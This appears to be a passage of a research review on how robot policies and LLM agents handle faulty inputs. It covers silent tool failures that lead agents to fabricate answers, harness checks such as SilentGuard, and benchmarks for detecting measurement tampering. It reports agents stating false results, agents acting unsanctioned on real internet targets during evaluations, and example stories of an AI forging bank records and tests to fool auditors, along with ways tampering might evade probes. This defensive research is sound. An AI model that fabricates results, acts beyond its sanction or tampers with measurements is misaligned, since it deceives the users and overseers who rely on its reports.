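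Training with black images might help a model handle old images from a frozen camera because it learns to recognise an unreliable camera, or because it learns to depend less on the scene camera at all times. A comparison of two training methods favours the second explanation. When the researchers blacked out either camera, each in 10 percent of examples, π0.5 succeeded in 86 percent of runs with a black scene camera but only 13 percent with a frozen one. When they blacked out only the scene camera, again in 10 percent of examples, it succeeded in 34 percent of runs with a frozen scene camera. The difference was larger for GR00T, at 58 percent after scene blackouts alone and 7 percent after blackouts of either camera.

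A model that must cope with the loss of either camera can't permanently ignore one of them. It has to respond to the black image when it appears, and a frozen image gives no such cue. Training with blackouts of the scene camera alone therefore probably improved results more by making the model rely less on that camera in general than by teaching it to detect the fault.

Suh and colleagues also tried to supply that knowledge directly. They trained π0.5 on some old images, with a flag for each camera that indicated whether its picture was current. The flags gave the model the variable c, the condition of the channel, so it didn't have to infer it. With a frozen wrist camera, the model succeeded in 5 of 50 runs, compared with 1 of 50 after the same training without flags. When the flags were set to "current" for frozen images, all five successes disappeared. But with a frozen scene camera, the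 flags seemed to make things worse, and none of these differences was statistically significant. So it isn't clear that this model would act well even with correct information about which camera had failed.

### Repairing the image first

Some systems clean up the robot model's input without changing the model. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to restore damaged frames before the policy received them. They trained it on pairs of clean and artificially damaged frames, penalising differences between its output and the clean frame. To make the output look realistic, they also trained it against a second network that tried to tell restored images from real ones.

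Restoration worked very well for some kinds of damage. When black lines covered half the image, π0.5's success rate fell from 90 percent to 2 percent, and the restoration network brought it back to 87 percent. With a black square over the middle of the image, restoration raised success from 65 to 89 percent. With random noise, though, it lowered π0.5's success from 87 to 79 percent. It also lowered the success of SmolVLA, a smaller model, on clean images, from 43 to 33 percent on one set of tasks and from 58 to 47 percent on another. The network processed every frame, damaged or not, and Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching it on only after something has detected a fault.

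The result with the black square needs some caution because the network can't recover what the square covers. It has to infer the missing part from the rest of the picture and from what it learned in training. Its training frames came from successful runs of the same tasks, where the scenes were familiar. If somebody had moved an object to an unusual place behind the square, the network might have filled in the usual scene. The policy would then receive a clean, plausible picture that was wrong, with no sign that part of the view had been missing.

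Nor would it help with a frozen camera, because an old frame has no damage to remove.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues point out that a robot can't see around a spot on its lens by moving the camera, since the spot moves with it. But moving the camera could help the robot tell the spot from an obstacle in the room, because only the obstacle would shift within the picture. Their system doesn't use this test.

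### Asking what removing the fault would change

Several things may be wrong at once, and some of them may not matter. Sobolewski and colleagues therefore define attribution by asking how much a robot's risk of failure would fall if one disturbance were removed:

Δₖ = r(c, s) − r(c without k, s)

In this formula, s is the scene and the task, c is the set of disturbances present, and r is the probability that the robot fails. If fog raises r from 0.2 to 0.7, Δ for fog is 0.5. A disturbance can be obvious in the picture and still have a Δ near zero.

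Measuring Δ directly would mean running the robot many times with and without each disturbance. Sobolewski and colleagues instead trained a separate model to estimate it from a single image and the task instruction. The model represents the scene as one set of numbers and each known disturbance as its own block. Training pushes a block towards zero when its disturbance is absent. To estimate the risk without fog, the model sets the fog block to zero and recalculates, keeping everything else fixed.

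The researchers checked these estimates against actual failure rates. When several disturbances affected OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, the estimates had an average error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was between 0.24 and 0.31 for GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which rated from 0 to 10 how responsible each disturbance was. The comparison puts these vision-language models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers treated their ratings as changes in probability and the models had seen only a few examples of the robot's successes and failures.

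A fairer comparison is the benefit lost by fixing the disturbance a model ranks first. For π0.5, following GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would have lost only 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 for the specialised model. For OpenVLA, the losses were about 10 points and 1 point, respectively. The VLMs were much better at choosing what to fix than you would expect from their numerical errors, though they were worse at predicting how a particular policy would react.

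Sometimes either of two disturbances is enough to make a robot fail, so correcting only one achieves little. For example, with both altered lighting and a shifted camera view, the model estimated that correcting the lighting alone would lower OpenVLA's risk by 4 percentage points, and correcting the view alone by 19. Correcting both would lower it by 86, close to the measured 85. Someone who tested one repair at a time might wrongly conclude that neither disturbance mattered much.

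The estimates were also accurate on a real robot arm. Near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points, and the model estimated 96. An extra object on the table raised it by 4 points. The model estimated 3, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol gave the object a responsibility score equivalent to 35. These tests used only one task and 25 runs per condition.

This is useful engineering, but the robot policy does none of the attribution. The researchers chose the list of disturbances and labelled the training images, and a separate model estimated the effects. Its estimates were slightly better without the policy's internal states, which other monitors use to predict failures. The method also treats blur, which is a fault in the image, the same way as an extra object on the table, which is a real change in the world. Both count as disturbances that somebody might remove. That is often enough for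 deciding what to fix, but a robot needs the distinction to decide whether to believe its camera.

*VLM-DEWM* also performs the diagnosis outside the VLM. Its robot keeps a database of where objects are, and the VLM must state what it expects each action to achieve. If the result differs, the system uses signals such as grip width and force to work out whether the robot dropped something or hit an obstacle. Recovery after deliberately caused failures rose from below 5 percent to 95 percent. But the system treats the database as correct when checking the VLM's plans, so a camera fault that adds a false position could make a good plan look wrong.

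Checks over time are particularly important for frozen cameras, because each frame from a frozen camera is a normal image. Sobolewski and colleagues' model examines one image at a time, so it lacks such a check. Suh and colleagues mention ActFovea, a system that works on the same principle as an engineer's residual. It checks whether the images, the robot's state and its actions are consistent with one another, and triggers a safe failure when old frames are being replayed.

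## Tests with tools that return wrong results

A software agent depends on tool results much as a robot depends on its cameras. An agent that handles a shop's orders has no access to the warehouse itself, only to the numbers a database returns. Unlike a robot with a frozen camera, a language model can sometimes work out the right answer without the tool, so researchers can test what it does when the tool returns a different answer.

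In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator result in which they had changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. No error message came with the wrong result. The models often copied it and made up a justification, and some were much less accurate than they had been without a calculator. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46 to 81 percent when the researchers warned it that the tool could be wrong and asked it to verify the output.

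The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's result. GPT-4 was right at least 91 percent of the time, and the larger models rejected most of the wrong results even for problems they couldn't solve themselves. The models had more trouble judging the object detector and movement planner of a simulated household robot. The best scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were about 60 to 70 out of 100, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. All these models are now old, but the finding that models trust tools too much when the tools fail silently comes from this study.

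### Errors with and without a message

Judging one result on request is easier than noticing a bad one in the middle of a longer job. Kraishan tested the harder case with 24 tasks, such as trading shares and booking travel, that each needed several tool calls. The six models were an ordinary model and a reasoning version from each of three families. In most of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan set the software around the tools to produce one fault. Three of the four kinds of fault came with an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth was a plausible wrong value.

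Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error, 58.8 percent with a wrong value and 26.8 percent with no fault. The rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of one another, even though the errors call for different responses. An agent can notice any of these errors just by reading the message, but it has to compare a wrong value with something else it knows. For example, it can notice that a reported fuel level is too high by comparing it with the size of the tank.

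These rates depend on how Kraishan measured noticing. Kraishan gave a separate language model one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without revealing whether there was a fault, and had it classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it therefore counted as not noticing. Kraishan also coded 100 trials by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9 percent of the 92 that both had coded. They agreed much less often about whether an agent had acknowledged a problem or explained it away, so Kraishan dropped that distinction. It would have been useful, because an agent that explains away a wrong value has arguably detected it but attributed it to the wrong cause.

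The 26.8 percent covers only fault-free trials in which the tool call under examination had succeeded, so it is roughly a false-alarm rate, though coding mistakes may account for part of it. Some of the complaints about wrong values would presumably have occurred anyway. If false alarms are just as common when the value is wrong, and independent of real detection, agents detected the wrong value itself in about 44 percent of trials:

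(58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44

False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. At these rates, if one tool result in 100 were silently wrong, 100 results would produce about 0.6 correct complaints and 26.5 false ones. Only about one complaint in 46 would be right, so someone who stopped the agent at every complaint would soon give up.

In all three families, the reasoning versions noticed wrong results less often than the non-reasoning versions, by 6.2 points for Claude, 4.0 for DeepSeek and 16.6 for Qwen, though only the Qwen difference is clearly reliable. The reasoning versions may have noticed some problems while reasoning but left them out of their written responses. Kraishan also told one pair of Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.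 Sun and colleagues' warning had worked much better, perhaps because their models had only one result to think about.

A wrong value had little effect on what the agents did. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3 percent of the time. The fault changed only what the agent read, so its main effect was probably on what the agent told the user.

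### When half the data is missing

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and graded the final answers of four agents in 2,100 runs with a deliberate fault. Depending on the model, agents answered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs and stated a false answer as fact in 6 to 26 percent. In the rest, they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

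The kind of fault explained more of the variation in false answers than the choice of model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3 percent of runs ended in a false answer. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3 percent of runs ended in a false answer, and in 78.1 percent the agent failed honestly. In one run with partial data, the agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

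To test whether the content of the result caused the false answers, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault at the same point in the task and varied only what the tool returned. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2 percent of runs, an empty result in 19.8 percent and an explicit denial in 16.0 percent. They call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the data when it first sees it and bases its answer on it. In 91 percent of runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating the call would have returned the same data, but every task had another route to the answer.

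An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value lowered false answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall, but with partial data the rate went from 38 to 40 percent. Most of these agents had added up the rows correctly, and the result suggests that they didn't realise some were missing, rather than that they were hiding a problem they knew about.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. They compared agents that wrote some reasoning with agents that wrote none, while Kraishan compared ordinary models, already instructed to work step by step, with models that deliberated longer. The two results seem to contradict each other, but they could both hold if some reasoning helps an agent catch a bad result and more of it adds little.

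Whether a model responds truthfully to an unusable result can depend on the result's status label. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, using a tool that never returned a usable value. When the result carried an error status, the model never gave a false value or a false reason for withholding one. When the status was "ok", it did one or the other in up to 45.3 percent of responses. The rate was highest when the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]", which is as easy to see as an error message.

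Some of those responses repeated the placeholder as the balance, so the rate includes these as well as invented numbers. The simplicity of the task may also help explain the perfect score with explicit errors, since Kaynar and colleagues' agents gave false answers in about 15 percent of runs even after being plainly denied access.

### Silent faults in public interfaces

Researchers caused all of these faults deliberately, but similar ones are common in ordinary services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs (application programming interfaces), which programs use to request data from other programs. Ten of the APIs could ignore a misnamed filter, count everything and report success. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records when the correct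 count was 4,225.

Three APIs also silently dropped a filter when its value contained a typo, and six of the 14 tested on long pages returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Altogether, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault.

It's debatable whose mistake this is. The agent, or the documentation it followed, used the wrong filter name, and the API accepted it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, argues that a silent failure belongs to the whole chain of agent, connecting software, API and tool. Often no single part is broken. The agent still faces the same practical problem as with a faulty sensor, because it receives a normal-looking number that doesn't answer its question.

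Nothing in the number itself reveals the fault, and asking again returns the same number. But different requests to the same API should be consistent with one another, like the related measurements that engineers compare to find a bad sensor. Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or doesn't, so the counts N must satisfy this identity:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

If 120 records meet A and 30 of those also meet B, a working tool returns 120 for "A", 30 for "A and B", and 90 for "A and not B". The last two counts add up to the first. A tool that ignores B returns 120 for all three requests, so the last two add up to 240, which shows the fault. The table uses invented counts to show what the same requests would return under other faults.

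| Behaviour of the tool | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 | No fault to catch |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Yes |
| Adds one to every count | 31 | 91 | 122 | 121 | Yes |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Matches B too loosely | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | No |

In the last row, B might be "belongs to batch_1", and the tool might also match batch_10. It then counts 15 too many records as B and 15 too few as not B, so the errors cancel out and the tool passes the check. A tool that gave consistent false answers to every request would also pass. The check can raise a false alarm if some records have no value for B, because they may appear in neither of the first two counts.

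### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

Dip and colleagues gave seven open models a catalogue of 400 invented records and asked how many records met a given set of two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only counts, and in runs with a fault, the fault lasted for the whole task. With no protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of those runs. The count identity let the researchers separate two failures that a final score does not distinguish, which are reporting a wrong count because nothing has alerted the agent and reporting it despite an alert.

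The researchers then had another language model judge each result and attach its opinion. When the judge saw only the request and the response, 71.7 percent of answers were still wrong. The fault understandably went unnoticed, because the response contained no sign of it. When the judge also saw the results of the consistency check, it flagged 82.4 percent of the runs with a fault and 13.9 percent of those without one. Even then, 71.2 percent of answers were wrong, because the agents reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of the flagged runs.

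The agents noticed at least some of these warnings. After a direct warning from the check, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The grading counted wrong numbers the same with or without a caveat, although one with a caveat is better.

An agent can also doubt a result without outside help. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put plausible errors into web search results, document summaries written by another model, and code output. The 14 models repeated the error in an average of 68.0 percent of search runs, 40.1 percent of summary runs and 35.5 percent of code runs.

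Trusting a search engine over one's own memory is often sensible, so the researchers also looked at questions the models had answered correctly without tools. On those questions, the rates were still 56.4, 26.8 and 33.5 percent. For example, every model correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving the altered search results. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, abandoned 33 to 40 percent of their correct answers.

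The clearest evidence that models can notice a conflict without acting on it comes from the reasoning of two Qwen models. When they gave the wrong code output as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 percent of runs and contained the correct value in 73 and 64 percent. The figures for two GPT models were far lower, but the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning. Across search and code, only 4.2 percent of the final answers that repeated an error included a warning to the user.

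Yang and colleagues also trained probes on three models' activations from just after the code tool returned its first result. The probes separated correct from altered results almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. But half of the altered numbers had the wrong sign, so a probe could do well partly by detecting implausible numbers, without finding any representation of a broken tool.

### Why agents report numbers they doubt

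One explanation, which Dip and colleagues take from earlier research, is that training and benchmark scoring reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Consistent with this, agents did better when they were explicitly allowed not to answer. With only a warning from the consistency check, 70.1 percent of answers were wrong. Adding a short prompt that allowed the agent to say the count "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 percent. With the prompt but no warning, 73.3 percent were wrong, which would fit the idea that an agent needs both a reason to doubt the number and an acceptable alternative to reporting it.

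Sethi and colleagues found a similar effect when they required the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Telling the model to verify the result, without naming an alternative to answering, reduced the rate only to 6.5 percent. But the more effective instruction also listed kinds of unusable result that closely matched the faults in the test. Every result in the test was unusable, so the study doesn't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data.

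The reward for guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues' models could often have given their own correct answer, which would also have satisfied any pressure to answer, but they gave the tool's wrong answer. They seem to have deferred to the tool in particular. Six models repeated wrong code output 40.2 percent of the time when it came from a tool call, but only 1.8 percent of the time when the same output came from the user. The models' access to tools also differed between the two conditions, so the source of the output may not account for the whole gap.

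Changing the training reward had little effect on how often models repeated errors from search results. Yang and colleagues trained three open models with rewards for correct answers, whether or not the search results were accurate. The rate of repeated errors fell from 83.1 to 80.6 percent for one model and rose slightly for the other two. Training the models to prefer responses that resisted the error lowered the rate in all three, but by less than five percentage points. Both methods added only modest training to already trained models, and the first did not reward abstaining.

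Dip and colleagues trained a small model to refuse. It also refused under new kinds of fault, but only when it could see the result of the consistency check. So training can change how a model responds to evidence of a fault without enabling it to detect the fault by itself. A better test of the explanation would train otherwise identical models with different rewards for abstaining and give them the same warnings.

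A simpler possibility is that agents continue because they have no specific alternative. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) attached warnings to suspicious tool results in multi-step tasks, and task completion across four models rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. Each warning described the problem and listed other tools the agent could try. In separate tests, removing the list eliminated the benefit, while making the description vaguer made no measurable difference. Permission to say "cannot be determined" may also work by giving the agent an alternative.

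### Taking the decision away from the agent

Dip and colleagues' solution, SilentGuard, works in the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls, so it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. When a count fails the consistency check twice, the harness removes the number before the agent sees it, and it accepts only counts that have passed. The researchers also tested SilentGuard on three of OpenAI's frontier models. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in runs with a fault.

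| Model | No protection | Warning | Warning and permission not to answer | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0 | 70.1 | 18.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

Sol did worst without protection but responded best to a warning. Terra and Luna often reported the number even when they were warned and allowed not to report it. The open models averaged 18.2 percent, with a range from 0 to 59 percent. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore be nearly useless on another, but withholding the value worked on all of them.

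When the researchers told the three frontier models to run the consistency check themselves, only 4.5 percent of their answers were wrong. The instruction would have looked successful if the study had tested only broken tools, but on tasks without a fault, the share of correct answers fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by not answering. In 95.8 percent of runs with a fault, the open models said that the count couldn't be determined, and their correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. The check also misses some faults. When the researchers ran the harness without a model on six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong counts only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent.

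The results were more useful on nine real APIs, where the agents' documentation had one filter name wrong. The open models' wrong answers fell from 89.8 to 21.3 percent, and their correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. The frontier models' wrong answers fell from 57.8 to 8.9 percent. Most of the benefit came from a much simpler check, which returns an error if the request uses a parameter name that isn't on the API's published list. Agents handle an explicit error fairly well, and many found the right filter after seeing one for a failure that would have been silent.

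Kaynar and colleagues used a second model and some code to supervise their agents, partly by checking whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. The rate of false answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but with partial data it was still 32.1 percent, down from 38.3. Partial data is harder to catch this way because a total computed from half the rows does follow from the rows the agent received, so it passes the check.

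### Mistaking the real for a test

An agent can also make the opposite error and treat accurate inputs as part of a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems on the open internet. Willison (2026) quotes a UK AI Security Institute report on a separate evaluation in July 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Their targets included real people and organisations. Actions like these don't show whether an agent took its targets for part of the exercise or continued despite evidence that they were real.

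## Detecting tampered measurements from a model's internal states

SilentGuard catches a faulty tool because the tool's answers contradict one another. If someone has tampered with every measurement so that they all agree, there is no contradiction to catch. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of tampering inside models that predict the measurements.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for this purpose, including a working version of the diamond vault. Each case has a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements of whether a good outcome occurred, and a label for the true outcome. The language model reads only the text.

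The measurements in the trusted set always match the truth, because people understand these cases well enough to rule out tampering. Some measurements in the untrusted set are wrong, and the developers don't know which. This split could arise if developers first trained an AI to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then trained it to earn rewards, which led it to act in ways they couldn't follow.

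When every measurement is positive, a case is a real positive if the good outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The developers have to build a detector that scores real positives above fake ones, using only the texts, the measurements and which set each case came from. The researchers used the true labels only to calculate each detector's AUROC and to train a comparison probe, whose score is a rough ceiling.

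A detector trained only on the trusted set may not work, because the rules "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" fit that set equally well. The same ambiguity is central to ELK, but here the developers also have the model's internal states and some untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree.

### A vault program in which every check passes

Each vault case is a short computer program. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then run some code, and the program takes three measurements: whether the highest shine in the vault is 5, whether the highest hardness is 5, and whether the printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one of Roger and colleagues' examples, the diamond disappears but all three checks pass:

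| Step | Contents of the vault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Diamond | All three checks are accurate |
| The protector replaces the shine function | Diamond | The shine check will always return 5 |
| The protector inserts a hard rock | Rock, diamond | The hardness check will pass even without the diamond |
| The protector replaces the description function | Rock, diamond | The printout will always list a diamond |
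| The robber removes the last item | Rock | The diamond is gone |

The shine and description checks are now faulty channels because the protector has replaced their code. The hardness check still works. It correctly detects something very hard in the vault, but the object is a decoy, so repairing the sensors would not change this reading. If the protector had left the description function alone, the printout would have shown no diamond while the other two checks passed.

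Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 simple templates, which never lead to successful tampering, and 76 harder ones. Trusted programs use only the simple templates. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs in each training set, 40 percent are real positives, 10 percent are fake positives, 35 percent have three negative measurements and 15 percent have a mixture.

The test set leaves out programs in which the diamond is still there but at least one check would have passed without it. This happens, for example, when the protector adds a decoy and the robber takes nothing. A detector that flagged every attempt at tampering could therefore score as well as one that tracked the diamond. Roger and colleagues accept this because either detector would remove an AI's incentive to tamper. But someone who wanted to know whether the diamond was safe would need the detector that tracked it.

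### Stories, rewritten texts and computer functions

For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. The stories describe the AI's plan but stop before the AI carries it out. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and examining the transactions. In one fake positive, the AI plans to copy the bank's website, email the auditor the false address, forge the transactions and imitate the voices of invented customers.

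In some untrusted stories, the AI earns real money through hacking or forgery, or outsiders try to make a success look like a failure. These stories make the task harder because a detector that only looked for suspicious words would do badly on them. The "true" outcome is GPT-4's judgment of whether the money would really be in the account, so a detector can only be as accurate as GPT-4 was.

In the third dataset, the model reads a text and a list of rules for rewriting it, such as "if the text is technical, add happy anticipation". It has to determine whether the condition in the last rule is true. If it is, the rewritten text should contain joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film, and the three measurements test for roughly these features. In one fake positive, the last rule applies only if the text contains an example, and it doesn't. But the text is technical, scientific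 and about a niche topic, so other rules add happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film.

In the fourth dataset, the task is to judge whether a computer function is correct, and the measurements are its test results. For instance, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Trusted functions have at most four lines. This dataset is the closest of the four to a problem programmers already have, but it is unrealistic in another way because the model can also read the tests.

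### Five ways to build a detector

Most of the techniques start with a language model that the researchers have trained on both sets to predict each measurement and whether all of them will be positive. To predict that a printout will list a diamond after a theft, the model probably has to represent something about the replaced function. The researchers then freeze the model and train a probe on its hidden state at the end of the text, where the model predicts whether all the measurements will be positive.

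The techniques differ mainly in which cases the detector learns to score high and low:

| Technique | Cases scored high | Cases scored low | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted probe | Trusted positives | Trusted negatives | All untrusted cases |
| Inconsistency probe | All trusted cases | Untrusted cases with mixed measurements | Other untrusted cases |
| Unusualness probe | Trusted positives | Untrusted positives, real and fake | All negatives |
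| Erasure probe | Trusted positives | Trusted negatives | Untrusted cases, except to choose what to erase |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Trusted positives | All negatives | Untrusted positives |

The trusted probe works only if it happens to detect the diamond rather than the measurements. Roger and colleagues compared it with two simpler baselines. One trains a new model on the trusted set, and the other uses the prediction model's confidence that every measurement will be positive, which might be lower when there is tampering.

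The inconsistency probe, which the paper calls "probing for evidence of tamper", relies on the fact that mixed measurements in the vault can only come from something like tampering. It is trained to distinguish cases with mixed measurements, where tampering partly succeeded, from trusted cases. The hope is that it will also detect tampering that succeeded completely, though it saw no such examples in training.

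The unusualness probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. The untrusted positives include both real and fake ones with the same label, so the probe isn't directly trained to separate the two. But if fake positives look stranger to the model than real ones, the probe should be more confident that the fake ones are untrusted.

The erasure probe first removes the direction in the hidden states that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive. Let d be the average hidden state of the untrusted positives minus that of the untrusted negatives, and let n be d scaled to length 1. Each hidden state z then becomes:

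π(z) = z − ⟨z, n⟩n

The term ⟨z, n⟩ is how far z extends in the direction n. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, m and t, where m is 1 if all the measurements are positive and t is 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and a negative is (0, 0). Since 80 percent of the vault's untrusted positives are real, their average is (1, 0.8). Erasing that direction leaves only a multiple of t − 0.8m, which is 0.2 for a real positive, 0 for a negative and −0.8 for a fake positive. A probe trained on trusted cases learns to give higher values higher scores, so it ranks the fake positives last.

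With no fakes in the untrusted set, the erased direction would be (1, 1), and the remaining t − m would be 0 for both real positives and negatives, so the probe could not learn to separate them. The gap between the two after erasure grows with the share of fakes. This toy case is far simpler than a real network, but it fits Roger and colleagues' finding that erasure beat the other techniques on the vault when fakes were common relative to real positives.

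Exclusion fine-tuning changes the model itself. The model might predict each measurement from whether the diamond is there and whether there are clues that somebody tampered with that measurement. It could then predict "all positive" from either the diamond or a full set of tampering clues. The researchers keep training it to predict individual measurements in every case, but they leave untrusted positives out of the training for "all positive". The diamond is always there in the remaining positives, so the model might keep the link from the diamond to "all positive" and lose the link from the tampering clues.

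The results gave that explanation little support. The vault score was 0.90 when the researchers dropped the training on individual measurements, which was supposed to preserve the separate clues, and 0.89 with the full technique.

### How well the detectors worked

The inconsistency probe scored 0.93 on the vault, and the unusualness probe scored 0.91. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later reran two of the datasets in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They give the inconsistency probe's original scores as 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories, so even the 2023 vault figure is somewhat uncertain. The second column of the table below shows how well each model predicted the measurements themselves.

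| Dataset and model | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Best detector without true labels | Probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, CodeGen with 350 million parameters | 0.93 to 0.97 | Inconsistency probe, 0.93 to 0.95 | Higher, by at most 0.07 |
| Stories, Pythia with 1.4 billion | 0.91 to 0.92 | Inconsistency probe, 0.86 | Close to 1 |
| Rewritten texts, MPT with 7 billion | 0.75 to 0.84 | Inconsistency probe, above the baselines | Clearly higher |
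| Functions, CodeGen with 2 billion | 0.73 to 0.82 | Simple baselines | Low, but far above the baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the vault result inconsistently. They write in their results section that no technique came close to the probe trained on true labels, but they list four that did in their summary table. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the inconsistency probe scored at most 0.07 below the true-label probe. This gap is small in absolute terms, but if the true-label probe scored near 1, almost all of the inconsistency probe's ranking errors were avoidable.

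On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted set scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. Whatever they had learned from the simple trusted stories gave the wrong ranking on the harder ones. A developer without true labels for the harder stories could not directly detect this.

In the rerun by Daniels and colleagues, the inconsistency probe scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect the improvement comes from random differences in training the prediction model, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. If they are right, repeating the same technique can change its score on the stories by about 0.1, so small differences between techniques in any single study are weak evidence that one is better.

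Anyone using a detector also needs to choose a threshold without true labels. For the vault, Roger and colleagues modelled the scores of all the positives as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real cases, and chose a threshold meant to let 5 percent of the fakes through. The actual rates were 3.8 percent with the inconsistency probe and 3.5 percent with the unusualness probe. The two groups may be harder to separate in messier data.

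The vault scores don't necessarily reflect an understanding of the code. When the researchers replaced programming keywords and other common words with random letters, the detectors did about as well as before. The models were apparently finding patterns that did not depend on what they had learned about programming languages in their original training. The detectors also worked about as well on action templates missing from their training, so it is less likely that they had merely memorised particular tricks.

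### Why failed tampering might give successful tampering away

There may be no guaranteed way to elicit hidden facts in general, but Roger and colleagues argue that failed tampering can often be distinguished from honest failure. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, the measurements are usually consistently bad: no shine, no hardness and no diamond in the printout. A failed attempt to fake the measurements often leaves them contradicting each other, as when an AI hacks one camera but not the other. Developers can therefore collect recognisable examples of failed tampering, even if they can't recognise tampering that fully succeeded.

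The results fit this argument reasonably well. The inconsistency probe did best on the vault and the stories, where mixed measurements are strong evidence of tampering. In the function dataset, an ordinary mistake can make a function pass some tests and fail others, so we shouldn't expect a probe trained on mixed results to detect tampering. The probe did worse than the simple baselines there. However, the models also predicted the measurements much less accurately in that dataset, which could explain the failure just as well.

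In one variant of the stories, the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The inconsistency probe stopped working, probably because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, which is false when tampering succeeds. Training a whole model from scratch on the same comparison raised the AUROC to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions. A capable AI that plans around its overseers would presumably also represent whether they will notice something, so the probe could fail in the same way outside this dataset.

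Training against such a detector may also remove the examples the detector needs. An AI rewarded for good-looking measurements has a reason to avoid leaving contradictions, so developers may eventually collect many examples of complete tampering and honest success but very few of partial tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create partial tampering by hand, or training a copy of the AI to tamper in a safe environment. Neither would help with tampering that leaves no trace even when it fails.

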